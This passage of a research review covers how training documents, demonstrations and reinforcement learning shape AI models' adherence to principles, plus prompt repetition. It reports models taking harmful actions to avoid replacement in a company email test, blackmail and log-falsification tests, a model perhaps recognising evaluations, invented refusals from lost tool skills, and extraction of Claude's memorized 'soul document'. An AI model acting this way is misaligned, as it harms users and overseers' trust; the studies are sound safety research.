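| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion weights | None | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| | 190 million | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| | 1 billion | 89% | 94% | 17% |

Changing 2% of the demonstrations usually had a larger effect than adding tens or hundreds of millions of tokens of documents. For the Gemma model, 164 demonstrations favouring the charter with no charter documents worked better than 190 million tokens of charter documents with ambiguous demonstrations. For GLM-4.5-Air, the documents had a larger effect than those demonstrations, but even a billion tokens of documents gave little protection against contrary examples.

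Most of these figures come from a single training run. The Gemma control models differed only in how much ordinary text they had read, yet their scores after ambiguous demonstrations ranged from 26% to 43%, so differences of ten points may mean little. The collapse after contrary demonstrations is far too large for such variation to explain, and it occurred in three models of different sizes.

Baines and colleagues also raised the price of the charter's crew. Models trained on ambiguous demonstrations kept choosing it at about the same rate, but models trained on the contrary demonstrations chose it sharply less often as the price rose. Training on a mixture also removed most of the effect of the documents, even though only 10% of the demonstrations favoured each rule and the other 80% fitted both.

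Reminding a midtrained Gemma model at test time to follow the charter by name did not significantly improve adherence, but giving it the full rules did. In a smaller Gemma model, adding phrases to the ambiguous demonstrations to say that the clerk had acted under the charter also had no strong effect.

Baines and colleagues acknowledge that Dispatch is a simple, artificial task, that they tested few model families, and that leading developers probably have better midtraining methods. The charter was also new to the models, whereas their pretraining data had included a great deal about saving money, so a familiar norm might last better.

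### Contrary examples in the company email test

The same paper tests a more serious norm by repeating part of the work on model spec midtraining. Starting from the midtrained weights that Li and colleagues had released, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on demonstrations of the safety spec and replaced some of them with responses that went against it. They then ran the company email test, in which a model can do harm to avoid being replaced. Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions this often:

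| Demonstrations that went against the spec | With spec documents | Without spec documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents still halved the rate of harmful actions when 2% of the demonstrations were contrary, a much better result than in Dispatch. But when the contrary share reached 20%, the midtrained model took harmful actions 67% of the time, as often as the original model. Qwen3-32B returned to its original rate of 51% only when 80% of the demonstrations were contrary. Both models did better with the documents than without them at every share tested.

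Familiarity could explain some of the difference from Dispatch, but the other demonstrations probably matter at least as much. In the email experiment, the remaining 98% taught the model to follow the spec, whereas in Dispatch they were neutral, so nothing in the fine-tuning data opposed the contrary examples. A developer may be unable to remove every contrary example from a large dataset, but can make sure it also contains many clear examples of the intended behaviour.

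Li and colleagues had reported that documents gave more protection, with harmful actions rising less steeply. But in that experiment, their midtrained model already took harmful actions about half the time without any contrary demonstrations, which left less room for an increase.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six small models, adding versions that received no cheese demonstrations. This let them ask whether the demonstrations strengthened the effect of the documents:

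I = [T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

T is how strongly a model expresses the value being tested, either affordability or American culture. If the documents simply make a model more favourable to that value, the two brackets are equal and I is zero. Seven of the 12 estimates were positive, one only marginally, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the largest effect for American culture but none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo showed the opposite pattern. Demonstrations can therefore draw out a value described in documents, but not reliably in models of this size.

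### Rules that the demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations can weaken a described rule even without contradicting it. In another Dispatch experiment, all the demonstrations clearly favoured the charter, but two of its seven rules, the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals, never decided a case. The documents covered these rules, but a model could get every demonstration right while ignoring both rules.

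GLM-4.5-Air followed the two held-out rules 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without that training. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents helped, but both models still followed these rules far less reliably than the demonstrated ones.

About half the documents about the charter worked through a specific case. For example, one memo explained why a clerk was wrong to assign a run by registry rank when another crew had more deferrals. When Baines and colleagues replaced the case-based documents about the held-out rules with general descriptions of equal length, the gain on those rules shrank in both models.

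They also removed the worked cases for every rule from the corpus of a smaller Gemma model, then trained the model on ambiguous demonstrations. Adherence was 37%, compared with 65% for the usual documents and 22% for the control. Worked cases may matter especially for a charter like this one, because applying it means comparing several numbers in the right order. The replacement documents still contained short illustrations, so the experiment did not test descriptions without examples.

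A second invented setting, Python 4, gave similar results with facts about a programming language. In this fictional version of Python, every line ends in two semicolons, counting starts from one, and programmers must write large numbers with underscores. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about the language, then demonstrated four of its rules in coding examples and held out four others. This table shows how often the models used the held-out rules when a task called for them:

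| Model | No coding examples | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

About a tenth of the examples were ordinary chats, and none used a held-out rule. Control models scored about 1% or less, so the scores in the table came from the documents. The models got better at the demonstrated rules as they lost the others. A plausible reason is that the examples taught a narrower version of Python 4, made up of only the rules they showed.

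More documents slowed this loss in the largest model. The table gives that model's results after 200 million tokens about the language. With 40 million, it used the held-out rules 41% of the time before the coding examples and 11% after 1,024 of them. The contrast with Dispatch suggests that adding documents protects a rule better against examples that omit it than against examples that contradict it, although the two settings also differ in other ways.

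Meanwhile, the models solved more Python 4 problems overall, including problems whose reference solutions used a held-out rule, which they mostly solved without using that rule. Baines and colleagues therefore warn against treating success at a task as evidence that a model has adopted a rule. Similarly, a hotel with satisfied guests might assume that its assistant follows a disclosure rule, even though few of the guests' questions test it.

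### Unrelated and harmful fine-tuning

Later training on unrelated subjects can also weaken a principle. *Alignment midtraining for animals* tried to teach compassion for animals to a Llama model with 8 billion weights by training it on about 3,000 documents that presented animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. The model scored 77% on 26 questions about animals, as graded by another language model, compared with 40% for a model trained on chat examples. After both models had trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, the one trained on documents no longer scored higher.

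The study was small, with about 5 million tokens of documents, and it tested a value through written answers, which are closer to professed agreement than to adherence. In the Dispatch models, the effect of training on documents about the charter survived 100 million tokens of general instruction training. But those models had trained on many more documents, and the ambiguous demonstrations seem to have restored much of the effect. Before those demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air picked the charter's crew only 33% of the time, partly because it often gave unusable answers. A test straight after unrelated training may therefore miss some of what the model has retained.

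Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI systems survived supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training. But O'Brien, a co-author, reports that adding such documents to pretraining did not help when the team later fine-tuned models on risky advice, a kind of training that can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a later project by some of the same researchers, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave a model a way to attribute harmful examples to a special context, rather than trying to make its good conduct resist them. They wrote 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" context, marked by a newly invented token, and normally elsewhere. After training a model with 120 billion weights on these documents, they fine-tuned it on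 18,447 conversations containing harmful financial, medical and sports advice. The system prompts in these conversations placed the model in the quarantine context.

They then tested the model without the marker. It gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same conversations and prompts but not the documents. On a range of other safety tests, the misconduct rates were 17% and 41%. So the documents limited how far the bad conduct spread, even though every example in the last stage of training was harmful.

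The method did not work reliably with related models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts that resembled those used in training could bring the misconduct back even without the marker. Openly asking for harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning, then dropping the request afterwards, was simpler and worked at least as well. Both methods require the developer to know which training data needs the special prompt, so they protect less against a few bad examples that nobody has noticed.

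### When reinforcement learning leaves the principle open

In the experiments so far, the last stage of training was usually supervised fine-tuning. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and when Baines and colleagues used it, they found that the charter documents had less effect. They trained the base version of a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights on the documents, then added the weight changes to the finished assistant made from that base. They then trained the assistant on ambiguous Dispatch cases, rewarding it for correct assignments.

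After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the assistant was only 8 percentage points more likely than a control to follow the charter, and both mostly chose the cheaper crew. After supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of case, the gap was 20 or 34 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever successful habit the model already has, and before this training the assistant chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's (32% of the time against 26%).

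When the model reasoned before answering, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage at first, which shrank slightly over 256 training steps. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

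OpenAI tested whether the effect of documents about good and bad AI behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to conduct. It gave the three model copies from its experiment with these documents supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. It left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The three copies had similar general abilities afterwards.

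The models' conduct differed consistently only on the multiple-choice questions, and there by less than in the original research. In tasks with tools, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored best on not colluding with other AI agents and not falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. Scores on every chat test except the one about blackmail improved during reinforcement learning. On the tests less similar to the documents, this later training affected conduct more than the choice of documents did.

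OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. It used one kind of document, inserted at one point in training. It also suggests that such documents might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, which could make its conduct look better than it is.

### When reinforcement learning supports the principle

Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents did last through reinforcement learning. They began with four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class:

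1. One had only ordinary fine-tuning on chats and tool use, mostly harmless work such as mathematics and coding.
2. Another trained on documents about Claude's constitution before the same fine-tuning.
3. A third trained on the documents and then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
4. The last trained on the documents and then on answers to questions about its values and beliefs.

The researchers then trained all four versions with reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. They tracked scores on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, on questions about the constitution, and on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report in a shorter account of the work that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout, misbehaving less and showing more actively admirable conduct.

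Comparing the first two versions best shows what the documents contributed, because both versions went through the same later stages. In a separate test of why Claude models misbehaved, the researchers put a Haiku-class model through a reduced version of their alignment training. Its misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning would eventually have taught the first version everything the documents taught the second.

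### Why OpenAI and Anthropic got different results

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning model the size of o4-mini | Haiku-class model |
| Documents | Fictional AI systems choosing between a good and a bad action | Claude's constitution and how Claude behaves |
| What reinforcement learning rewarded | Correct answers to reasoning problems | Harmless behaviour |
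| Tests | Multiple-choice questions, chats and tasks with tools | Misconduct scenarios, questions about the constitution and an automated assessment |
| Outcome | Expected differences mainly on tests close to the documents | Lead lasted on all three kinds of test |

The reward is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning further encouraged the behaviour the documents described, while OpenAI's neither encouraged nor discouraged it. The experiments by Baines and colleagues fit this explanation. Their documents worked better in the email test, where most of the later demonstrations supported the spec, than in Dispatch, where the later training was compatible with more than one rule until a few contrary examples settled the choice. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't show that the documents' effect would survive training that rewards misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues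 say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed tests if its training encourages that.

The content of the documents may also matter, since Anthropic's documents described the character the model would later play, while OpenAI's described other AI systems. But Tice and colleagues got lasting benefits from the kind of document OpenAI used. Those benefits appeared mainly on multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI also found the expected differences.

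Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Both companies used a version of the same blackmail scenario, and on that test the copy of OpenAI's model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than the other two copies. The results diverge mainly on tests that only one company ran. In Anthropic's misconduct scenarios, an AI system can do harm to reach its goal or protect itself. Documents about an AI's character may be especially useful there, and less useful when a model has to decide whether to cheat on an impossible coding problem.

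Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. *Announcing Geodesic Research* describes a project that could help. In it, researchers repeat this kind of midtraining and fine-tuning on large open models, then train the models with reinforcement learning on realistic tasks with tools. This would test the documents' effect under the kind of training that increasingly shapes commercial models, where rewards may sometimes favour breaking the rules.

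## Reciting principles without following them, and other costs

### The document Claude Opus 4.5 had memorized

The experiments with the trading charter showed that a model can keep describing its principles after its behaviour has changed. It may also have memorized much of their original wording. In late November 2025 Richard Weiss, an AI researcher, got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a document of about 14,000 tokens on the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. Although the document stated norms, the episode tested only whether the model could recall them.

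*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account of trying to extract Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day the model was released. Earlier Claude models had often invented sections when he tried this, so he was wary when Opus 4.5 mentioned one called "soul_overview". He had the model produce the text ten more times, and the only difference he saw was a dropped parenthetical.

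To recover the whole document, Weiss had several instances of Claude reconstruct it together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*. Agreement between instances is useful evidence that the text is accurate, because a model making up a long passage will usually word it differently each time. Some sentences could still be wrong, since instances with the same weights can make the same mistake.

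Weiss also considered whether Claude could be copying the text from a hidden prompt. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes him as calling it "too lossy to be runtime injection", meaning that a model copying from its prompt would have made fewer errors. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reports that Reddit users got identical wording for parts of the document.

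Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said the extractions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Anthropic staff called it the "soul doc", a name Claude had also picked up. Askell didn't say how many times Claude had seen the document, so the case doesn't show how much repetition such memorization takes.

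### Did the model add anything?

Some readers argue that Claude also recalled content that was never in the original. Their main example is a passage on behaviours that a business can switch on for its users, where the extracted text lists explicit sexual content first. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit such content, and the constitution published in January 2026 does not include that example.

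They suggest that reinforcement learning altered the model's memory of the document. If a model draws on a remembered document when it answers, rewarding the answer can also change the weights that store the document. The remembered version could then drift towards whatever wording leads to higher scores.

This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's published constitution is about two and a half times as long as the extracted text, so it is clearly a different version, and Anthropic may have removed the example. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved their models' average recall of the constitution, which counts somewhat against general drift but doesn't rule out a few distorted passages.

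The extraction contained some errors that almost certainly came from the model. In places it repeated a passage word for word, which would be unlikely in a written document. Comparing the extraction with the exact version of the document used to train Opus 4.5 would show which other passages the model invented. Without that comparison, a model's recital is only a rough guide to what its developer wrote.

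### Disclosure and revision

If a developer trains a model heavily on a document, users may be able to recover its text from the model. This does little harm if the document is already public, like Claude's constitution, which Anthropic publishes partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. But Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity requests and jailbreaks. If a developer taught a model confidential guidance through the same kind of training, an attacker might extract it and look for gaps.

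Paraphrasing the guidance would make the model less likely to repeat it word for word, but it wouldn't keep the content secret. The training is meant to teach the model that content, and users can ask about it.

Memorized principles are also harder to revise than a system prompt, because changing them takes more training, whereas a developer can replace a prompt immediately. Anthropic calls its constitution a living document, so this will matter each time it changes a principle. A model trained on two versions of a principle might confuse them. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact after another, many of its wrong answers about earlier facts contained material from later ones. Two versions of the same rule could be even easier to mix up.

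Starting again from a newly pretrained model helps only partly, because the extracted document is now on the web, along with any errors and a lot of commentary. Future models may be pretrained on this material unless developers filter it out.

### Recall as a measure of adherence

Kutasov and colleagues knew that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without following it. Because their models with better recall also behaved better in the blackmail test, the researchers conclude that the models internalised some of the content as well as memorising it.

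This makes recall a useful early check when a developer compares similar sets of documents, but it may be misleading when another part of training changes. Reinforcement learning, for example, raised recall but not the scores on open-ended questions about values, so a developer who tracked only recall would have seen steady progress. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why only recall improved.

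The models still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently when the fine-tuning data included high-quality answers that followed the constitution, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. If they are right, the model has partly learned the constitution as facts about someone else.

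Asking about "you" therefore seems a better test than asking about "Claude", though neither question shows what the model would do when it has something to gain.

Google DeepMind found a clearer separation between recall and conduct when it trained Gemini 3 Flash to have certain positive traits. To measure recall, the researchers asked the model questions such as "What are three important values?" without describing any situation. Another model scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched a trait in the source document, and the researchers averaged the scores.

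Training on documents improved recall much more than fine-tuning on example conversations did, but the conversations improved conduct more dependably. A developer who chose between the two methods by recall would therefore have picked the wrong one. Recall also improved before conduct did.

Some failures of adherence appear only over several turns, such as a model abandoning its view when the user pushes back. Google DeepMind therefore had an auditor model spend five turns trying to get the tested model to violate a given trait. Before each turn, the auditor decided whether to increase the pressure, reduce it or change its approach. The researchers found this test especially useful for improving their method, because it was harder to overfit to than a fixed set of questions.

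### How sensible examples add up to a bad habit

Google DeepMind wanted to teach a model traits such as "appropriate agency". In one early dataset, users made vague requests and the model asked what they meant. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model began to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?"

The examples were meant to teach "if a request is vague, ask". But they included no clear requests, so a model that always asked would have fitted them equally well. Google DeepMind describes the general problem as learning "always do Y" from too many examples of "if X then Y".

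A simplified calculation shows how much ordinary examples can help. Suppose a share q of the training requests are clear and should get a direct answer, and the rest are vague and should get a question. If the model ignores the difference between them, the lowest average loss it can reach on the choice between asking and answering is:

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

A model that can tell the requests apart can bring this loss close to zero, so learning the difference can reduce the loss by at most H(q). This maximum reduction is zero if there are no clear requests, about 0.06 if they make up 1% of the data, 0.33 at 10%, and 0.69 at 50%. Even with a few clear requests, learning when the rule applies therefore reduces the loss a little, but it can reduce it much more when they make up a larger share.

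*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure directly in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers reject the premise. The model also learned to reject true premises in questions of the same format. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it.

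The researchers then trained models with different numbers of false claims to reject and true claims to accept. Removing some of the false claims or adding true ones made the models less likely to reject true claims. This fixed much of the problem, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Correcting a user's mistake is a behaviour, and close to a norm against flattery, so this result is more relevant to principles than most research on facts.

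A model can apply statements about its own identity too broadly in the same way. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data taught it who had made it, yet it sometimes said that the institute that made it had also made other companies' models. A developer that writes thousands of documents about its own assistant should therefore check what the model says about other assistants.

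Wording can also become an accidental cue. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses came from one set of coding problems. The finished model sometimes responded to formal language with unrequested code. Similarly, if a developer's rules or scenarios are rewritten by a language model in a distinctive style, the model trained on them might follow the rules more readily when a user writes in that style.

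### Finding the patterns before training

Reading examples one at a time will not reveal a pattern that is harmful only because it is so common. Google DeepMind built a three-step check for this:

1. Scan: a language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring structures, phrases and behaviours.
2. Cluster: the researchers merge similar findings and keep only those that appeared in more than one scan.
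3. Count: for each remaining pattern, a language model checks a larger sample and counts how many examples contain it, using both a loose and a strict definition.

The researchers used this check when a version of Gemini did worse on the test in which a therapist's client tries to get the model to confirm a delusion. They found that many training answers began by validating the user's feelings, and suspected that this made the model too ready to accept the user's view of events.

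To test this, they removed the examples with such openings and retrained the model. Answers with these openings fell from 26% to 20%, but the model confirmed delusions about as often as before. They also removed examples that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Answers that began this way fell from 52% to 41%, again with little effect on the delusion test. Every version trained on the synthetic conversations still did much better than the model trained without them.

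The suspected cause was therefore probably wrong, at least in this set-up. The experiment still showed that a model can pick up a habit from its examples without any change in its safety scores, and that removing the examples does not entirely remove the habit. Google DeepMind notes that documents have the advantage of being able to describe good conduct without also teaching the format of a particular set of chat answers.

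### Lost abilities

Narrow training data can also make a model worse at other tasks. Google DeepMind's early attempts to train Gemini on documents often severely reduced its abilities. The researchers suspect this was partly because they started from a model that had already learned to chat, and training on documents could remove some of those skills. Starting from a pretrained model and teaching it to chat afterwards seemed to work better.

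Training on their synthetic conversations, none of which used tools, also made some models worse at using tools. This loss of skill can be hard to distinguish from better conduct. In Lowet and Kurzeja's control experiment, for example, one addition reduced both leaking and skill with tools. A model that has forgotten how to use a tool may invent a reason for not acting, which looks like a principled refusal.

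Google DeepMind found that mixing the synthetic conversations with the model's ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot, and was safer than fine-tuning on the ordinary data first and then on the synthetic conversations alone. In the final experiments, scores on coding tasks and in comparisons of chat answers were mostly unchanged. Teaching principles therefore doesn't have to reduce a model's abilities, but the developer has to test whether it does.

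A loss in performance can also be limited to prompts with a certain format. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks used headings such as "Context:" and asked for very short answers. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in this format without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its performance fell by 14%, while a comparison model, Qwen2, changed only slightly. A developer who teaches rules through a fixed template could miss a similar loss if the evaluation never uses that template.

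### What repeated prohibitions can teach

To teach a model what it should not do, developers can write documents that describe the bad behaviour and warn against it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that a model can learn the content of such a document and ignore the warning.

Most of their experiments tested facts. They invented six false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences before and after the text to say that it was false. They trained a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on the documents and asked it 50 questions about each claim. The table gives the share of answers consistent with belief in the claims:

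| Training documents | Belief |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| The same, with warnings before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Warnings that also gave the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Claim denied within the sentence itself (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The model understood the warnings when it read the documents in its prompt, where its rate of belief was only 15.3%, so the problem arose when it learned from the documents during training.

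Other labels also failed to stop a smaller Qwen model from believing the claims. Its belief rose from 12% to over 97% even when the documents described the claims as fiction, for example, or as only 3% likely to be true. This may help explain why Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI systems changed Claude's conduct even though they were clearly fictional.

The researchers also tested behaviour by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, each preceded by a warning not to respond that way. The model became misaligned about as often as one trained on the same conversations without warnings. The result did not hold for every model they tested, so the evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence about facts.

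To investigate why this happens, the researchers trained a model on documents with repeated warnings, together with answers to 150 questions that kept it from endorsing the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as it did without the answers, but continued to deny the claim. When the researchers removed the answers and continued training, belief in the claim quickly returned. A model can therefore learn these documents without believing the claim, but ordinary training seems to favour belief.

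The position of the negation in a training document matters a great deal. "The assistant does not deceive guests" puts the negation in the sentence itself, as in the documents that worked. A long story about an assistant that deceives guests, with a note at the end condemning it, is much riskier. Showing the assistant telling the truth and explaining why would be safer, and would also teach the model what to do. By the same reasoning, marking an old version of a constitution as withdrawn may not stop a model from learning it.

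Even a correctly placed negation can leave an unwanted association. The 7% in the table came from documents saying that an invented man was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but often wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in his job. Excluding words about dentistry from the loss cut the rate to 1.6%. A model trained on thousands of statements that it does not blackmail people might similarly come to associate itself with blackmail. It is unknown whether this would affect its behavior, and it may matter less for a model that already has a clear idea of how it should behave.

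### Traces inside the model

Narrow training can also leave a constant bias in a model's internal activity, even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents about false facts. The others had been trained to give harmful advice, hide a word in a guessing game or express a preference for cats, so the evidence is mostly about training on facts and only partly about conduct.

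The researchers gave each model, before and after this training, the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. They measured its activity on the first five tokens and averaged the difference:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training)

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at token j in a middle layer. The researchers translated this difference into words and also added it to the model's activity while it wrote. For a model trained on documents about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When they added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

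They then asked a language model to work out what each of the 33 models had been trained to do. With these results and up to five exchanges with the trained model, it identified the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The training was therefore much easier to detect inside the models than in their answers, but such a trace does not necessarily mean that a model behaves oddly in ordinary use.

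Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always being slightly more likely to write about cakes. When they removed this bias, three small models became worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, but the result for the third was unclear. A large corpus about one company's AI principles could create a similar bias, though the study did not test this.

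Mixing in ordinary text reduced the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 web pages. Even 4,000 pages clearly reduced the traces, and with as many pages as documents, the language model could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the added text also weakened belief in the false facts, most noticeably in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. A developer who mixes in ordinary text to avoid side effects should therefore check that the model still learns the principles, and may need a different mixture for each model.

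## Repeating rules in the system prompt

A developer can also repeat and reword a rule in the system prompt, which needs no training and takes effect immediately. Unlike repetition during training, this doesn't change the model's weights. A second copy only gives the model more text to draw on in that conversation, and may put the rule closer to where the model writes its answer.

Most experiments on this used ordinary questions, invented facts or simple instructions, such as a word limit or a language to answer in, so they are weaker evidence about norms that a model has some reason to break.

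### What a second copy changes

Language models use earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each token, the model gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. Suppose a rule is P tokens long and appears n times among T other tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly, the rule's share would be:

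share = nP / (nP + T)

If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token rule among 5,000 other tokens would get 1.0% of it, and a second copy would raise that to 2.0%. Real models spread it unevenly, giving each token a score and a weight proportional to the exponential of that score. If all copies had the same scores, n copies would have the same effect as adding log n to the score of every token in a single copy. A second copy would add 0.69, but after ten copies it would take ten more to add the same amount.

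The position of each copy matters too. The model processes a rule in the system prompt before it reaches the guest's question, so the question can't affect how the model represents the rule. If a copy of the rule follows the question, the model can process that copy in light of what the guest asked. Two copies in a row at the top of the system prompt don't have this advantage.

### Repeating the whole prompt

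The clearest gains come from sending an entire prompt twice. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven commercial models from early 2025, including versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The tests covered science, mathematics, general knowledge and two tasks about finding an item in a list. When the models were told not to reason, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none, though the threshold for significance was fairly lenient.

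Repeating the prompt helped more when its parts were in an awkward order, for example when the answer options came before the question. In one task, the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone.

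When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, the benefit of repetition mostly disappeared. Repetition helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. The researchers expected this because a model often begins its reasoning by restating the question, which already supplies a second copy. The technique is therefore likely to help less with reasoning models.

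These experiments repeated whole prompts, so it is unclear how far their results apply to repeating a single rule. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question in reading and general knowledge tests and found no effect.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) includes a side experiment that is closer to restating a rule. The prompt asked whether the writer of a social media post was depressed and requested only a yes or no. The researchers added a final line that repeated the yes-or-no instruction in other words. Performance improved by more than 10% for some Mistral models and by around 1–2% for most others, but fell for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The repeated rule concerned the format of the answer, so part of the improvement may have come from answers being easier to score.

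### How instructions fade

A system prompt's share of attention shrinks as a conversation grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly its influence inside a model shrinks. The experiments gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same passage written by a person, and compared the model's internal activity at the same points in the passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank with the number of tokens since the prompt, t, approximately as:

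difference ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights. The difference therefore shrank by a factor of about 3.5 to 5 when the text after the prompt was ten times as long.

A model can still follow an instruction after this direct influence has faded, because its own earlier replies carry the instruction forward. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could no longer identify the prompt's details or style from the later text, but it could usually identify the prompt's language. A model that has been writing in French will tend to continue in French. The same process could help or harm adherence to a principle. If the hotel assistant has been candid in its first ten replies, they support candour in the eleventh, but an early lapse could also make later lapses more likely.

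To test whether more attention would help, Xiang used a system prompt to tell a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer only in French, then raised the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grew with the length of the text. This increased the share of outputs that stayed entirely in French over 2,048 generated tokens from 31% to 94%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

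The boost was far stronger than adding one copy of a rule. For a 20-token instruction 2,000 tokens back, the setting used on the smaller model would multiply the instruction's attention weight by about ten before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, which by the calculation above is like having ten copies of the instruction.

Results in conversations were less clear. The larger model chatted for eight turns with a user who wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. It stayed in French throughout 25 of 32 conversations without a boost, 27 or 29 with growing boosts, and 27 or 28 with constant boosts of the same average strength. These differences are too small to be statistically significant, and there is no evidence here that the boost has to grow with the conversation.

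Extra attention also made the model talk about its instruction more. When Xiang forced the 1.5-billion-weight model to write to a fixed length, extra attention raised the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler that the model wrote after finishing its story, and in later turns of the conversations it discussed the instruction no more than usual. Still, a hotel assistant whose honesty rule is overemphasised might start telling guests that it is honest when they are trying to book a room.

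### What a reminder could do

A developer usually can't change a commercial model's attention scores, but can insert the rule again as the conversation continues. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 50-token rule stated once would get 0.1% of it after 50,000 other tokens. Repeating the rule every 2,000 tokens would keep the copies' combined share at about 2.4% however long the conversation lasts, while adding about 2.5% more text. The latest copy is never more than 2,000 tokens away, and it can be placed after the request it applies to.

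The attention a rule receives is a poor measure of its effect, so reminders may help less than this calculation suggests. Xiang found that trained models give a lot of attention to some tokens that carry no particular information about the prompt. A reminder also adds text that the model may answer or comment on. Leviathan and colleagues leave repetition over several turns to future work, so their results don't show how often a reminder should appear.

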